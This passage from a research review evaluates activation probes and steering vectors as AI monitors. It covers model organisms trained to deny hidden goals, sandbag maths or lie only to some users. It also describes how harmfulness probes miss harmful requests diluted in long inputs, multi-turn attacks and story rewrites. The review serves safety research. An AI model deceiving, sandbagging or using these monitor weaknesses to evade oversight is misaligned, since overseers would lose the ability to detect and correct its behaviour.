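By a rough calculation, worse ranking explains about half of the fall in balanced accuracy from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the organisms, and a badly placed threshold explains the other half. If scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with the same spread, the organisms' AUROC of 0.75 puts the group averages 0.95 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would give a balanced accuracy of Φ(0.48) = 0.68. For prompted lies, the AUROC of 0.91 gives about 0.83, close to the 0.85 that the probe achieved, so the threshold was well placed there. The researchers set the threshold for the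 organisms in the same way, to flag 1% of Alpaca answers, but it no longer fell between the lies and the honest answers.

The Did-You-Lie probe had the same AUROC on the organisms but a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which doesn't necessarily make it a better monitor. Under the same assumptions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 that actually flagged 1% of honest answers would catch about 9% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. To reach 0.65, it would have to flag about 13% of honest answers. The higher figure may therefore mean the threshold produced many more false alarms than intended. Real scores needn't be normally distributed, so this is only a guide, but it shows why balanced accuracy should be reported with the false-positive rate.

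### Separating the training from the behaviour

The organisms' lies differ from the prompted lies in two ways. The organisms learned to lie through fine-tuning, and they deny something about themselves instead of answering trivia questions wrongly. To separate these differences, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts they had used to create the gender organisms. The model then told the same kind of lie without fine-tuning.

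The Apollo probe also failed on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. The unrelated-questions classifier did about as badly, at 0.51 and 0.65–0.70. Fine-tuning can't explain these failures, so these detectors apparently don't work on this kind of denial. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90–0.93 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained version must be due to the fine-tuning.

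Fine-tuning could have this effect because it makes a real lie harder to detect, or because it instils the belief less firmly than a system prompt does, in which case some of the denials aren't lies. The second explanation seems at least possible, since the organism on this model showed the intended gender in only 60% of the held-out translations. The comparison also covers only one of the three families of behaviour.

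### A larger probe on the same organisms

*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on the seven of these organisms based on Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, usually one that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. The main probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. The researchers trained a separate copy for each organism on that organism's activations for the same transcripts.

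They removed the chain of thought from each denial, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", then inserted "Yes" and "No" as answers and scored each one. They used the difference between the two scores as the result, to cancel anything that raises both equally. The baseline was the organism's own probabilities for the two answers. The same researchers trained the eighth and last organism to promote a fictional company called Bird Labs.

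| Organism | Probe AUROC | AUROC of the organism's own answer probabilities | Probe recall at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praise for Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Gender (male) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Gender (female) | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
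| Maths sandbagging | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms. This shows that the low scores in Cooney and colleagues' study didn't reflect a limit on what activations can reveal. But the probe's median AUROC, 90.8%, was no better than the 91.3% from the organism's own answer probabilities, which require no training data or access to activations. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught a median of only 40% of lies, and the answer probabilities caught 39%.

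The baseline may be strong partly because Cooney and colleagues trained these organisms to deny particular behaviours, but not to give steady probabilities when someone asks whether the denial was true. A model under pressure to hide its lies might also learn to keep those probabilities steady. A probe could then have an advantage over the baseline, but this test doesn't show one.

In a separate comparison with control questions like those of Cooney and colleagues, the large probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The transcripts still included the chain of thought, which stated the hidden goal in every lie, so the large probe may have detected the stated goal. Linear probes on a single layer, trained on the same transcripts, reached 0.74–0.86 depending on the layer. The large probe's more flexible design therefore accounts for between about half and all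 of the improvement.

*Telling FIBS* also tested political falsehoods told by models developed in China, which had not been trained to lie for the study. Probes reached at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, while the Qwen models' own answer probabilities scored 0.70–0.96. This is the more encouraging result for probes, but the truthful and false answers make different claims, and the truthful ones came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so the probes could be responding partly to content. A judge also labeled the answers by what they said, so the labels don't distinguish lies from errors by a model that had learned the official account as fact.

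### The maths organism

The researchers suggest that the probe's AUROC of 0.63 on the maths organism may not be a failure. Training taught this organism to deny that it underperforms, but it may not believe that it does when they question it. Its reasoning tends to describe it as "trained to underperform", whereas the gender organisms' reasoning states that they know the user's gender. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a recall of 6%.

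This explanation risks being circular. If low scores from two detectors count as evidence that the organism wasn't lying, a detector can hardly fail. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers first gave the organism a maths problem and left its wrong answer in the conversation. AUROC on its later denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Perhaps the problem activated a belief that had been absent. This would fit the organism's behaviour on held-out maths questions, where it nearly always reasoned about underperforming.

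But with the wrong answer added, every lie follows a visible instance of the hidden behaviour, while the honest examples follow answers that show none. The falsehoods in the probe's training data mostly contradict something earlier in the conversation, so the probe may be detecting such a contradiction here. A control could insert a wrong maths answer before both the lies and the honest denials. If AUROC stayed near 0.93, the change in belief would be the more likely explanation.

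### A lie to some users and the truth to others

The Bird Labs organism tells both enterprise and free customers that it does not have a goal of promoting Bird Labs, but this is a lie only for enterprise customers. A line in its system prompt states which type of customer it is talking to. When enterprise customers ask about graphics processors, it steers them towards renting from Bird Labs. With free customers, it was trained to stay close to the original model. On held-out questions about processors, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 replies to enterprise customers and in none of 159 replies to free customers.

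With the enterprise line in the prompt, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With the free-tier line, it flagged only 2% of the denials at the same threshold. *Telling FIBS* describes the two behaviours as personas and suggests that the free-tier persona "believes" that it has no hidden goal. On this view, the probe was right in both cases, because the free-tier denials were true.

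AUROC for the free-tier denials was 0.745, so they still tended to score higher than honest answers about other goals. A trace of the enterprise goal may remain, or questions about promoting companies may raise scores whatever the answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

If belief depends on context in this way, a low score applies only to the context in which the auditor asked the question. An auditor who questioned the organism as a free customer would get a denial and a low score, both of which could be correct, but would see no sign of what happens to enterprise customers. To find the goal, the auditor would have to know which line of the prompt activates it, or try enough contexts to come across it.

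It would also help to know whether either persona has any knowledge of the other. The researchers could ask the organism, with the free line in place, how it advises enterprise customers. If it denied favouring any company and the probe gave a high score, the knowledge would be detectable even while the goal was inactive, and auditors could look for it without finding the trigger. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the free-tier persona might lack the knowledge or the probe might have missed it.

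## Harmfulness probes on long inputs, borderline requests and updated models

A harmfulness probe flags a user's request if a helpful answer could enable harm. A person can usually label such a request by reading it, without knowing what the model believes. So when the probe fails on new data, wrong labels are a less likely explanation than they were for lies trained into a model. The new data can still differ from the training examples in many ways. Companies already rely on these probes. Google DeepMind, for example, uses them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

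### Trigger words and instruction patterns

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each classifier on last-token activations from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary requests. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections was above 98%. The classifiers recognised only 0% to 43% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests not used in training. Because neither collection includes ordinary requests, this result shows that most scores fell below the threshold, but not that the classifiers ranked harmful requests below ordinary ones.

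To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labeled 63–92% of these harmless requests malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, the classifiers correctly labeled 83–100% of them harmless, so they had apparently learned how the harmful collections phrase instructions. They also flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. This is the same problem as in the two-feature example, except that the style here consists of phrasing and vocabulary.

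The models were right at least 96% of the time when the researchers asked them directly whether a request was harmful. Perhaps a model doesn't fully work out the answer until something asks for it. David and Fomin (2026) applied this idea in *Prompted to Discriminate* by appending a short instruction to classify the request and reading the probe at the end of the instruction. On datasets the probe wasn't trained on, this raised the average AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B by 3.8 points. Asking for a meaningless label, "A" or "B", raised it by 3.6 points, while appending an irrelevant fact made almost no difference. Asking for a decision seems to matter more than what the decision is about, so the gain is little evidence that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

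Training on more datasets helps, but probes still do worse on datasets left out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of harmful requests, other attacks and ordinary prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can predict their labels by recognising the dataset. Reweighting the examples and removing dataset-specific directions didn't close the gap between the two scores.

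### Synthetic training data and real conversations

A more careful synthetic dataset can produce a probe that works fairly well on real text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. This is a broader target than harmful requests, because a question about medical treatment can also be high-stakes.

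The researchers first asked GPT-4o for examples directly, but these relied too much on particular words. They then had it invent situations and write several requests for each, varying the tone, length and language. They discarded examples whose stakes were ambiguous or that a word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

On six outside datasets, five of them containing natural text, the best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. This is good evidence that probes trained on synthetic data can still work well on other data. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test data. The probes would probably do worse on real traffic, which would include such cases.

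At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The probe used about a millionth of the computation of the more compute-intensive monitors. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic training data still helped even with 256 such examples.

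Filtering the training data didn't remove every trigger word. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency". Harmless text around a harmful request could also lower its score. In one example, a request for a Barcelona itinerary ended by asking how to harass people on the streets. Much longer surrounding text makes this problem worse.

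### How long inputs hide a harmful passage

Averaging a probe's score over all tokens, as the Apollo probe does, can hide a short harmful passage in a long input. Suppose each of 50 harmful tokens scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags inputs that average above 0. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same passage raises the average from −1 to only −0.9997. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the average scores of harmless long prompts will differ from each other by much more than 0.0003.

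In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes and set their thresholds on short inputs. To make long test inputs, they placed a harmful or harmless request before, after or among large amounts of code. The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks.

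An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it still computes an average. If each harmful token in the example gets 1,000 times the weight of any other token, the harmful passage gets 99.9% of the weight in the short prompt but only 5% in the long one. The long prompt's score is about −0.74, so the probe still misses it. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

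Taking the highest token score instead of an average avoids dilution but causes more false alarms. Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. If token scores are independent, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens has a 0.01% chance of triggering the probe, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The researchers' MultiMax probe, which adds up the highest scores from several learned directions, missed 0.4% of long attacks. It flagged 7.8% of long harmless inputs, and a version with twice as many directions flagged 82% of them.

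Their preferred design calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest window score. A harmful passage can dominate its window however long the input is, while a single odd token has less influence.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
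| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs worked about as well as the new design, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, also found a design that handled long inputs well after training only on short ones.

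The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the 8% of inputs on which the windowed probe was least certain. The combination had a lower error than either detector alone, but the error bars were wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Two other kinds of attack remained difficult to detect. In multi-turn attacks, a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. The windowed probe missed 26% of these, perhaps because no short passage is clearly harmful on its own. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. A probe based on a moving average missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The new designs therefore largely solve the problem of detecting a harmful passage in a long input, at least for synthetic inputs of this kind, but they don't make a probe robust to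 determined attackers.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

False alarms on cybersecurity questions point to a second difficulty, which is that a security team analysing malware and a criminal adapting it may use much the same vocabulary. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) studied this with 70 pairs of requests written by a language model and reviewed by hand. Each pair contains a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, in similar wording.

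The difference-of-means probes were trained on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. On a broad test of AdvBench requests and safe XSTest prompts, AUROC was at least 0.996 for all five models, but it fell to 0.701–0.860 on the pairs.

The probes did still respond to the difference within most pairs. The harmful request outscored its partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. Three invented pairs show why this isn't enough for a usable threshold:

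| Topic | Score of harmful request | Score of harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 7 |
| Fraud | 6 | 4 |
| Harassment | 3 | 1 |

Every harmful request here scores 2 points above its harmless partner, but the topic changes the score by up to 6 points. A threshold that catches all three harmful requests also blocks the harmless requests about malware and fraud, while one that blocks no harmless requests catches only the harmful request about malware. AUROC is only 6/9, or 0.67, because it also compares harmful requests with harmless ones from other topics.

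The thresholds from the broad data performed poorly on the real pairs:

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
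| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

At the same thresholds, the probes blocked at most 1.2% of safe XSTest prompts. These prompts often use a dangerous word in an innocent sense, whereas the harmless requests in the pairs concern dangerous material. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence of how a probe will handle requests from security researchers or content moderators.

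Moving the threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz chose it using some of the pairs and tested it on the others, the average of the two error rates was still 23–33%. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same broad data, blocked too little instead: they blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

Probes trained on the pairs themselves did much better, with AUROCs of 0.980–0.995 on held-out pairs in the three models tested. However, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 0.955 after the same kind of training. The labels in these pairs can therefore still be predicted largely from wording, so the probes' high scores don't establish that they had learned to recognise harmful intent.

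A more practical remedy is to train on a broader collection. Schwarz used about 3,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and corrected the difference of means for variation within the data. With thresholds set on other requests from this collection, the new probes caught 87–97% of harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13–26% of harmless ones. On three further sets of pairs, they blocked 5–14% of harmless requests but caught only 56–91% of harmful ones. The new probes also read different tokens than the earlier ones and used the models' chat format, so the training data may not explain all of the improvement.

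### When the model changes and the probe doesn't

A developer may also update the model after training the probe, which can shift the activations while the probe's weights stay the same. If the direction separating harmful from harmless requests turns by an angle θ, the separation along the probe's direction falls to cos θ times its original value. With normally distributed scores and unchanged noise, a turn of 35° would lower an AUROC of 0.95 to about 0.91. Other changes in the activations could make the loss smaller or larger.

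In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how much AUROC fell after model updates for probes that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and prompts the model should refuse. The tests covered two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, twelve updates and six layers. Some updates quantized the model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, including QLoRA, which fine-tunes an already quantized model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

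| Update | Probes with a large drop | Probes with AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, with the added weights kept separate | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, with the added weights merged into the model | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning makes sense, because quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. Across all updates, 57% of the privacy probes had a large drop, compared with 36% of the harmfulness probes and 8% of the refusal probes. The harmfulness figure understates the risk from fine-tuning, because a third of the tests involved quantization, which caused only about 16 large drops in the whole study. At least half of the harmfulness probes must therefore have had a large drop after fine-tuning.

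AUROC also understates the damage. The median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 in AUROC, but the median loss of recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points. The study's 2,520 results come from only two models and a dozen updates, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models or updates.

More reassuringly, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that probes trained on four base models kept working on versions fine-tuned for chat or reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17–35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

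The choice of test data may explain part of the disagreement. Duan's refusal probes, whose performance rarely dropped by much, also learned to separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. Tsatsos chose layers that worked well and averaged over eight tokens, while Duan included a fixed range of layers and read only one token. A probe that still works after a model update can also keep making the same errors. In one benchmark, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of the safe prompts that sounded harmful.

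Developers can estimate which probes to recheck first, but these estimates can't replace the checks. Duan trained predictors on information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, and how well the original probe separated its classes. For types of update absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For a model absent from the training data, the predictor was hardly better than the simple average.

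Stale probes were surprisingly easy to repair. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the updates had moved the relevant information without erasing it. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels:

1. Run the old and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts.
2. Fit a map from the updated activations to the old ones.
3. Apply the map to each new activation before scoring it with the old probe.

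This repaired all 111 stale probes in a smaller test. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC, which is a lenient threshold, but the typical probe regained nearly all of it. The repaired harmfulness probes scored 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. The repair depended on pairing activations correctly, since maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse.

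A developer who replaces a model with an unrelated one can give both models a common set of coordinates by describing each activation by its angles to several hundred shared examples. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that probes using these coordinates kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on a new model. These probes also degraded less than standard probes when models were updated, although transfer to some models failed.

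Training a model to lower a probe's score is riskier than an ordinary update. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. A developer who used the same probe for training and monitoring could wrongly conclude from the lower score that the behaviour had stopped.

### Labels for harm and labels for lies

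The labels in these studies are fairly reliable. Schwarz had a language model label 900 requests without seeing the original labels, and it matched them on 94%. McKenzie and colleagues found that people sometimes agreed more with GPT-4o than with each other about what was high-stakes. Some labels still depend on facts outside the text. For example, a request to test a company's network for weaknesses may be legitimate or criminal depending on whether the company gave permission, which neither a probe nor a human reader can tell from the wording.

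Harmfulness probes also seem to fail less severely than deception probes. On Schwarz's four sets of pairs, the original probes' AUROC never fell below about 0.65, while the standard deception probe's AUROC fell to 0.12 on denials of hazardous knowledge. The harmfulness probes still ranked requests better than chance, even where their thresholds were useless.

Better labels also make the remedies more practical. A company can collect long inputs, legitimate requests on dangerous topics and examples from its own users, have people label them, and use them for training and testing. It can't do the same for a model's spontaneous lies without first knowing which statements the model believes. But reliable labels help only with the kinds of input that someone has thought to collect. A probe that passed XSTest, which has clear labels, still blocked 69 of 70 legitimate requests.

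## Why one steering vector helps on some inputs and backfires on others

Like a probe, a steering vector can look good on average and still fail on particular inputs. Its failures can be worse than a probe's because it changes what the model does. For example, a vector meant to increase honesty could make the model less honest on a third of prompts.

### Measuring steerability on one input

Steerability measures how strongly a model's preference for the target behaviour responds to the steering vector. Tan and colleagues proposed the measure for multiple-choice questions. For a single question, it works as follows:

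1. Choose a range of strengths. Tan and colleagues used λ = −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.
2. At each strength, add λv to the activation at the last token of the question. Record m(λ) = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer), where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line to the seven values of m(λ) by least squares. The slope of the line is the steerability.

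These strengths are symmetric around zero, so the slope is Σ λ·m(λ) / Σ λ², and the denominator is 7. Suppose that m takes the values −3.2, −2.5, −1.8, −1.0, −0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 as λ increases. The numerator is then 10.5, so the steerability is 10.5 / 7 = 1.5. The target answer gets 27% of the two answers' combined probability without steering and 65% at λ = 1.

A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the target behaviour. Three invented inputs show how an average can hide this:

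| Input | Steerability | Odds of the target answer at λ = 1, relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 4.5 times as high |
| Second | −0.2 | 0.82 times as high |
| Third | −1.0 | 0.37 times as high |
| Mean | 0.1 | |

Reporting only the mean of 0.1 would make the vector look slightly helpful, although it backfired on two of the three inputs. Averaging m(λ) over the inputs before fitting the line doesn't help, because it gives the same 0.1.

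The share of inputs with a negative slope is therefore also worth reporting, but it counts a slope of −0.01, which makes no practical difference, the same as a slope of −1.0. The full distribution of slopes is more informative than either summary statistic.

### Reversals across 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues were the first to report this variation systematically. They built steering vectors for 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test for particular opinions, personality traits and risky tendencies. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. This is about the easiest kind of test for a steering vector, because the test questions came from the same source as the contrast data.

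Steerability still varied widely within every dataset and was negative for some questions in each. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

A vector that had nothing to do with the target behaviour would also have the reverse effect on about half of the questions, but most of its slopes might be close to zero. But in datasets with low median steerability, such as the one on myopia, the slopes often formed two clusters, and in some cases one cluster was below zero. In those cases the vector had a real effect on both groups of questions, in opposite directions, so some property of the questions must have determined the sign of the slope.

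A badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers repeated their search over layers for the worst datasets, the same layer was best for almost all of them. Changing the range of steering strengths also made little difference.

The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both main models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each dataset supplied both the contrast data and the test questions, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the contrast data produced a poor vector or the questions would be hard to shift with any vector.

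### How the answer format affects steering

Part of the variation comes from the multiple-choice format. The target answer can be A or B, and in the datasets about personality and opinions it can also be "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues balanced these letters and words in the contrast data, yet steering often worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or word, which they call steerability bias. This bias favoured B in a dataset about accepting neutral changes to the model's goals and A in one about self-awareness. "Yes" tended to be easier to steer towards than "No".

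The researchers measured the bias in two ways. They grouped the test questions by how the target answer appeared and compared the groups' mean steerability, which would be equal across groups if the format didn't matter. They also calculated how much of the variance between questions the A/B split explained, and how much the Yes/No split added after that. The two splits explained much of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

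The bias can make a vector backfire on half of a dataset. Suppose that a vector raises the target answer's logit difference by 0.3 per unit of λ, whatever its letter, and also raises B relative to A by 0.8. Steerability is then 1.1 when the target answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. If A and B are the target equally often, the mean is 0.3, but the vector backfires on every question where the target is A. If other influences add a variance of 0.36, the letter explains 64% of the total variance (0.64 of 1.00).

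Balancing the contrast data makes the activations for the letters cancel out of the average, but adding the resulting vector can still change which letter the model chooses. Later layers may convert part of the behaviour direction into support for B. Token position could also matter. The vector comes from activations at an answer letter already in the text, but steering acts at the token before the model writes its answer. Braun points out that these two positions involve different computations.

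Steerability bias also differs from an ordinary preference for one letter. A constant preference for B raises or lowers the line without changing its slope, so correcting for the preference doesn't remove the bias. It's better to ask every question twice, with the options swapped, and average the two slopes. In the invented case, the average is 0.3 for every question, which shows that the letter caused the reversals. Averaging doesn't change the vector, which would still push the model towards B.

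### One shift for different contexts

A more general explanation is that the same behaviour requires different shifts in different contexts. For pair i, let dᵢ be the activation with the target answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector v is the average of these differences.

Suppose that half of the contrast pairs come from a context where the difference is (4, 1) and half from one where it is (−2, 1). The steering vector is the average of these differences, (1, 1). Suppose also that the vector's effect in each context is its dot product with that context's difference. The effect is then 5 in the first context and −1 in the second, so the vector backfires on half of the inputs.

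The average push in this example is 2, and it had to be positive:

(1/n) Σ v·dᵢ = v·v = ‖v‖²

The squared length of a vector can't be negative, so if a model responds in roughly this way, the mean effect on inputs like the contrast data is almost guaranteed to be positive. We can infer very little from that mean about how many inputs the vector reverses.

Braun argues that steering fails mainly because the model doesn't represent some behaviours with a single direction, so adding a constant vector is too simple an intervention for them. *IDEEA* (2026) gives a similar explanation and proposes steering that depends on the input.

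The same numbers also fit another explanation. The second number may represent the behaviour, while the first represents an unrelated feature that happens to rise by 4 in one context and fall by 2 in the other. Then a single direction, (0, 1), would steer correctly in both contexts, and the problem would lie in the contrast data. Deception probes that transfer poorly raise the same uncertainty. Variation among the activation differences doesn't show which explanation is correct, so a researcher would have to look for another direction that works in both contexts.

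### A small part of the vector with erratic effects

Features unrelated to the behaviour can do damage out of proportion to their share of the vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measures how sharply a model's output responds to changes in the steering vector along different directions. Later layers greatly amplify small changes along a few directions, and the amplification varies erratically from one input to the next. This fits Shafran and Geva's results on the sensitivity of later layers.

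In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the part of the steering vector that lay along the 15 most sensitive directions typically accounted for only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. When the researchers steered with this part alone, the model favoured the wrong word on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. Removing this part from the vector improved longer replies in all 25 comparisons.

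This probably isn't the main cause of the reversals on multiple-choice questions. Removing the sensitive part barely changed the vector's effect on the first word of the reply, which is the only word that counts in a multiple-choice test. The reversal rates may include inputs on which the model already preferred the wrong word, because the paper counts an input as reversed if the wrong word is more probable than the target word after steering.

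### Different starting points and strengths

Inputs also differ in how strongly the model prefers one answer before steering. Take two inputs with a steerability of 1.5, one starting at m = −1 and the other at m = −5. At λ = 1, the first moves to 0.5, so the model now chooses the target answer. The second moves to −3.5, which gives the target answer only 3% of the probability. The vector raises m by the same amount in both cases, but someone looking only at the model's answers would conclude that it worked on the first input and failed on the second.

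An input's starting point explains weak effects better than it explains reversals. If the response to steering is linear, the starting point doesn't affect whether the slope is positive or negative. It could cause a reversal only if the response were curved, as when adding a little of the vector helps but adding more overshoots.

Braun looked for signs that inputs need very different strengths by measuring the lengths of the activation differences in 36 datasets. Within each dataset, the lengths clustered around a single value. Relative to that value, they varied about as much in datasets that were easy to steer as in those that were hard. What did distinguish the datasets was how long the differences were compared with the steering vector:

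R = mean(‖dᵢ‖) / ‖v‖

R equals 1 when all the differences point the same way, and it rises when they partly cancel. In the example with two contexts, the differences have lengths of 4.12 and 2.24 but the vector's length is 1.41, so R is 2.25. In Braun's data, R was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable ones. Cancellation also shortens the vector, which weakens its effect at λ = 1 even on inputs that it moves in the right direction.

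Braun concludes that inconsistent direction matters more than inconsistent strength. The evidence that direction matters is good, but the evidence on strength is more indirect, because the distance between the activations for two answers isn't necessarily how far steering must move the activations to change the model's choice.

Some newer methods vary the shift with the input. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected components of the current activation instead of adding a constant vector, so both the size and direction of the shift depend on the input.

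### Seven kinds of contrast data

If poor contrast data caused the reversals, better prompts should reduce them. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. Their contrast prompts included one or more of the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gave seven prompt types, since the two prompts in a pair would be identical without any of the three. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 questions at λ = 1.

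| Datasets | Mean change in logit difference | Questions moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Positive for all seven prompt types | 29–43%, depending on the prompt type |
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5–22.5% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

No prompt type was clearly better than the others. Across datasets, the share of reversed questions ranged from 3% to 50%. We would expect positive means from the argument about ‖v‖², so they aren't strong evidence that the vectors captured the intended behaviours.

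The vectors for different prompt types were surprisingly different, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Random variation in the sample of questions can't account for these differences, because for most datasets a vector built from 150 pairs of the standard type had a similarity above 0.95 to one built from 500. So collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help much.

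In Braun's thesis, a dataset that was easy to steer with one prompt type was usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Braun infers that reliability depends on how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data probably can't fix unreliable steering.

The results for individual questions complicate that conclusion, because the correlations between prompt types were much more mixed at that level. The vectors built from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others, so a question on which one vector backfires may respond well to another. If the model's representation of the behaviour fully explained the failures, we would expect the same questions to reverse each time. The contrast data therefore seem to influence which inputs fail, even if they have less influence on how many do. All seven prompt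 types used the same questions, so the experiment did not test whether a more varied set would produce a more reliable vector.

### Predicting which datasets will steer well

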